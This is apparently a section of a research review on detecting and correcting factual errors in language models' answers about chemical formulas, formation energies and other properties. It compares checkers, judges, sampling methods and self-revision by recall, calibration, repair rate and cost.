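Organisations with few reviewers may need to start with how many false alarms they can handle. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) measures how many errors a detector catches when the share of right answers it may flag is capped at between 1% and 15%. On formulas, the judge would meet such a limit, since it flags about 3% of the right ones, but the checker would not, since it flags about 25%. The two sampling methods would need stricter thresholds to meet it, and would then miss more errors.

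False alarms matter less if a program handles the flags and supplies the recorded value, as the checker does, because the model then rarely replaces a correct formula with a wrong one. The other three detectors can only flag a claim as doubtful.

For formation energies, the judge and semantic entropy performed about equally well. The judge probably uses less compute, because semantic entropy requires eight extra answers to each question.

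### Calibration of the checker's score

The checker also scores each answer by the share of its checked claims that pass. On the same 958 answers, Polat and colleagues found an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.093 for this score and 0.139 for the models' stated confidence.

The team then used Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to convert scores into probabilities. On 484 held-out answers, the ECE of the checker's score fell from 0.111 to 0.060, and its Brier score fell from 0.121 to 0.111. About 81% of these answers were right, so giving every answer 81% confidence would give a Brier score of 0.154. The checker's score therefore separates right answers from wrong ones to some extent.

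The checker's advantage over stated confidence is less certain. The team doesn't report results for recalibrated stated confidence, which might also have improved. In another test, the models stated their confidence along with the answer instead of afterwards. Their average confidence rose from 87% to 91%, but the ECE was 0.108, about the same as the checker's 0.111 before scaling. The two ECE values come from different sets of answers, so the comparison is rough. The checker also has an advantage in any such test, because its score and the grades rely on the same databases.

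Most answers contain only a few claims that the checker can test, so the score has few possible values. Each answer about physical constants had one such claim, so its score could only be 0 or 1, which is the same information as the flag.

Agreement between samples can also be used as a confidence score. On 50 GPQA questions, Ding measured an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.30 for agreement between GPT-4.1 mini's samples and 0.32 for its stated confidence. The program could read the stated confidence for only 39 of the questions. A score that combined the signals by rank had an ECE of 0.13. With so few questions, these differences are uncertain.

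### Higher recall without fewer errors

Sample agreement catches many of the wrong formation energies that the checker misses. Polat and colleagues added it as a second stage, run only on answers that the checker had not flagged, and had the model rewrite any answer that either stage flagged. Recall on formation energies rose from 19% to 94–95% where the program could read the values, but the error rate stayed the same or got worse.

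Recall rose because the second stage flagged almost everything, and flagging every answer would have given a recall of 100%. The second stage flagged 94% of Claude Sonnet 5's formation energies, including 94% of the correct ones, and its precision was 28%. Because it flagged correct and incorrect answers at the same rate, its flags gave no information about which answers were wrong.

The second stage also gave the model no value to copy, and only 46% of the flagged answers were correct after the model rewrote them. The repair rate was 80–97% when the checker flagged an error and supplied the recorded value.

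A made-up example shows how the gain can disappear. Suppose 31 of 100 formation energies are wrong and the second stage flags 94% of the answers, right and wrong alike. The model then rewrites about 29 wrong answers and 65 right ones. If it corrects 46% of those wrong answers but makes one in five of the right ones wrong, it fixes about 13 and breaks about 13, so the error rate stays at about 31%.

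In another test, the team gave the models the missing value, the recorded formation energy, for every question and told them to restate it as the final answer. Only 1% of the answers were then wrong or unreadable, compared with 33% under checker-guided correction. This test assumed perfect retrieval, and the team's realistic retriever fell far short of that for crystals.

### Trying again without outside evidence

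Polat and colleagues also tested three methods that give the model no reference value. In self-critique, the model reviews and revises its own answer. In Chain-of-Verification, it drafts an answer, plans questions to test its claims, answers them separately and revises the draft. The third method generates eight answers, ranks them and keeps the best.

The table compares them with checker-guided correction. The costs are for running all 528 prompts three times on four models. The cost of Chain-of-Verification is an estimate based on its number of calls.

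| Method | Model calls per answer | Cost | Formation energies wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1 | $26 | 31% |
| Self-critique | 3 | $79 | 38% |
| Chain-of-Verification | 4 | $106 | 30% |
| Checker-guided correction | 1.75 | $46 | 24% |
| Best of eight | 8 | $212 | 21% |

Self-critique corrected 35 wrong formation energies and made 55 correct ones wrong. Some of those 55 may have been marked wrong only because the grading program misread their minus signs. About a quarter of the Chain-of-Verification answers used a typographic minus sign that the program could not read. The 30% in the table comes from a regrading that allowed for this, but the team did not publish a similar correction for self-critique.

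Self-critique and Chain-of-Verification did not help much with the other claims. Self-critique changed the error rates for formulas and space groups by at most one point. Chain-of-Verification lowered the error rate for formulas from 21.7% to 18.8% and raised it for space groups from 5.8% to 6.0%. Neither method supplies a formula that the model never learned, such as that of a rare drug. Checker-guided correction lowered the error rate for formulas to 4%.

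Choosing the best of eight answers worked better than checker-guided correction for formation energies, probably because at least one answer often had the right value. For rare formulas, the answers tended to all be wrong in different ways. Checker-guided correction therefore worked better for formulas, and it also used less compute.

Best of eight also produced readable answers more often. Counting unreadable answers as wrong, it got 78% of the formation-energy questions right, compared with 67% for checker-guided correction. These figures imply that about 99% of its answers contained a readable value, compared with about 88% for the other method. Eight attempts give the model more chances to write the value in a form the program can read.

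Repeated attempts may also explain part of the gain from checker-guided correction. The checker flagged about 19% of the wrong formation energies (roughly 22 of 115), yet 45 wrong answers became right, so at least 23 of those 45 must have changed for another reason. The team compared a single uncorrected run with a majority vote over three corrected runs, so random variation and voting could both have contributed.

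### Why wrong numbers were steady in one study and scattered in another

Polat and colleagues found that formation energies varied between samples, but Venugopal and colleagues found that models repeated wrong band gaps and dielectric constants. The studies differ in several ways that could explain the conflict.

| | Steady numbers (Venugopal and colleagues) | Scattered numbers (Polat and colleagues) |
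|---|---|---|
| Models | 25 models, many small, none newer than GPT-4.1 and its contemporaries | Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Qwen3-235B |
| Temperature | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Property | Band gap, dielectric constant | Formation energy |
| Question | Composition only | Crystal form and conditions stated |
| Measure of spread | Entropy of distinct outputs, or variance, over ten answers | Share of the most common value, or entropy after grouping, over eight answers |

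Temperature alone could make the same model's answers look consistent in one study and varied in the other. If a model gives five one-token values probabilities of 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10%, it writes the first value 85% of the time at a temperature of 0.1 but only 34% of the time at 0.7. In tests on Mistral models, *HACK* (2025) found more errors with low semantic entropy at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1.

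Wrong answers can still be consistent at higher temperatures. Pawar and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question at a temperature of 1 and counted how often all ten had the same meaning when the model was wrong. The share ranged from 39% on ambiguous general-knowledge questions to 99% on questions about invented financial texts. The 99% may be too high, because the program grouped answers by text similarity and could have treated different figures as the same answer.

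The age of the models is probably not the whole explanation either. Ding used GPT-4.1 at a temperature of 1. Venugopal and colleagues also tested this model. In Ding's test, the model's most common answer made up 89% of samples on multiple-choice science questions but only 46% on competition mathematics questions, where the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Wrong answers to the mathematics questions often had no single repeated value. An older model can therefore give scattered numbers, at least at a higher temperature and on problems that require working out.

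The property a claim is about may matter if a model can recall some values and has to estimate others. Busch and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 could give 37% of a set of published solubilities to three significant figures, and that repeated answers tended to agree when a model recalled a value. Band gaps of common semiconductors appear in many textbooks, while formation energies per atom appear mostly in databases. But the band-gap task of Venugopal and colleagues drew on about 38,600 compounds, many of which probably have no well-known measured value to recall.

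The two studies' wrong answers also can't be compared on the same property. Both studies included questions about band gaps, but the apparent errors in one turned out to be correct measured values, and some of the steady errors in the other may have been too.

The measure of spread also matters, because sample agreement can count two nearly equal formation energies as a disagreement. Semantic entropy, which groups such values, had higher precision, so some of these disagreements must have been harmless. Venugopal and colleagues' results are also less uniform than the conflict suggests, since their abstract describes fine-tuned models as inconsistent on numerical tasks.

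The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because in both, the amount of variation is a weak guide to whether a particular number is right. One found little variation in many wrong numbers, and the other found wide variation in right and wrong numbers alike.

A first experiment would be to ask the formation-energy questions again at a temperature of 0.1. Eight answers from each of the four models to all 101 questions would cost about $14 at the average price per call in Polat and colleagues' study. If the models then repeated their wrong values, temperature would explain much of the conflict.

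Researchers could separate the other causes by asking at least one model from each study for the band gaps, dielectric constants and formation energies of the same compounds, at both temperatures. In each question, they should specify the crystal form and whether they want a measured or computed value. Applying both studies' measures of spread to the same answers would show how much the choice of measure matters.

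The experiment should also measure how well the spread separates right answers from wrong ones, because more variation does not always make errors easier to detect. Pawar and colleagues tested a detector that combined variation in meaning with token probabilities. When they raised the sampling temperature from 0.5 to 1.2, the detector's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.71 on one set of questions and fell from 0.70 to 0.46 on another.
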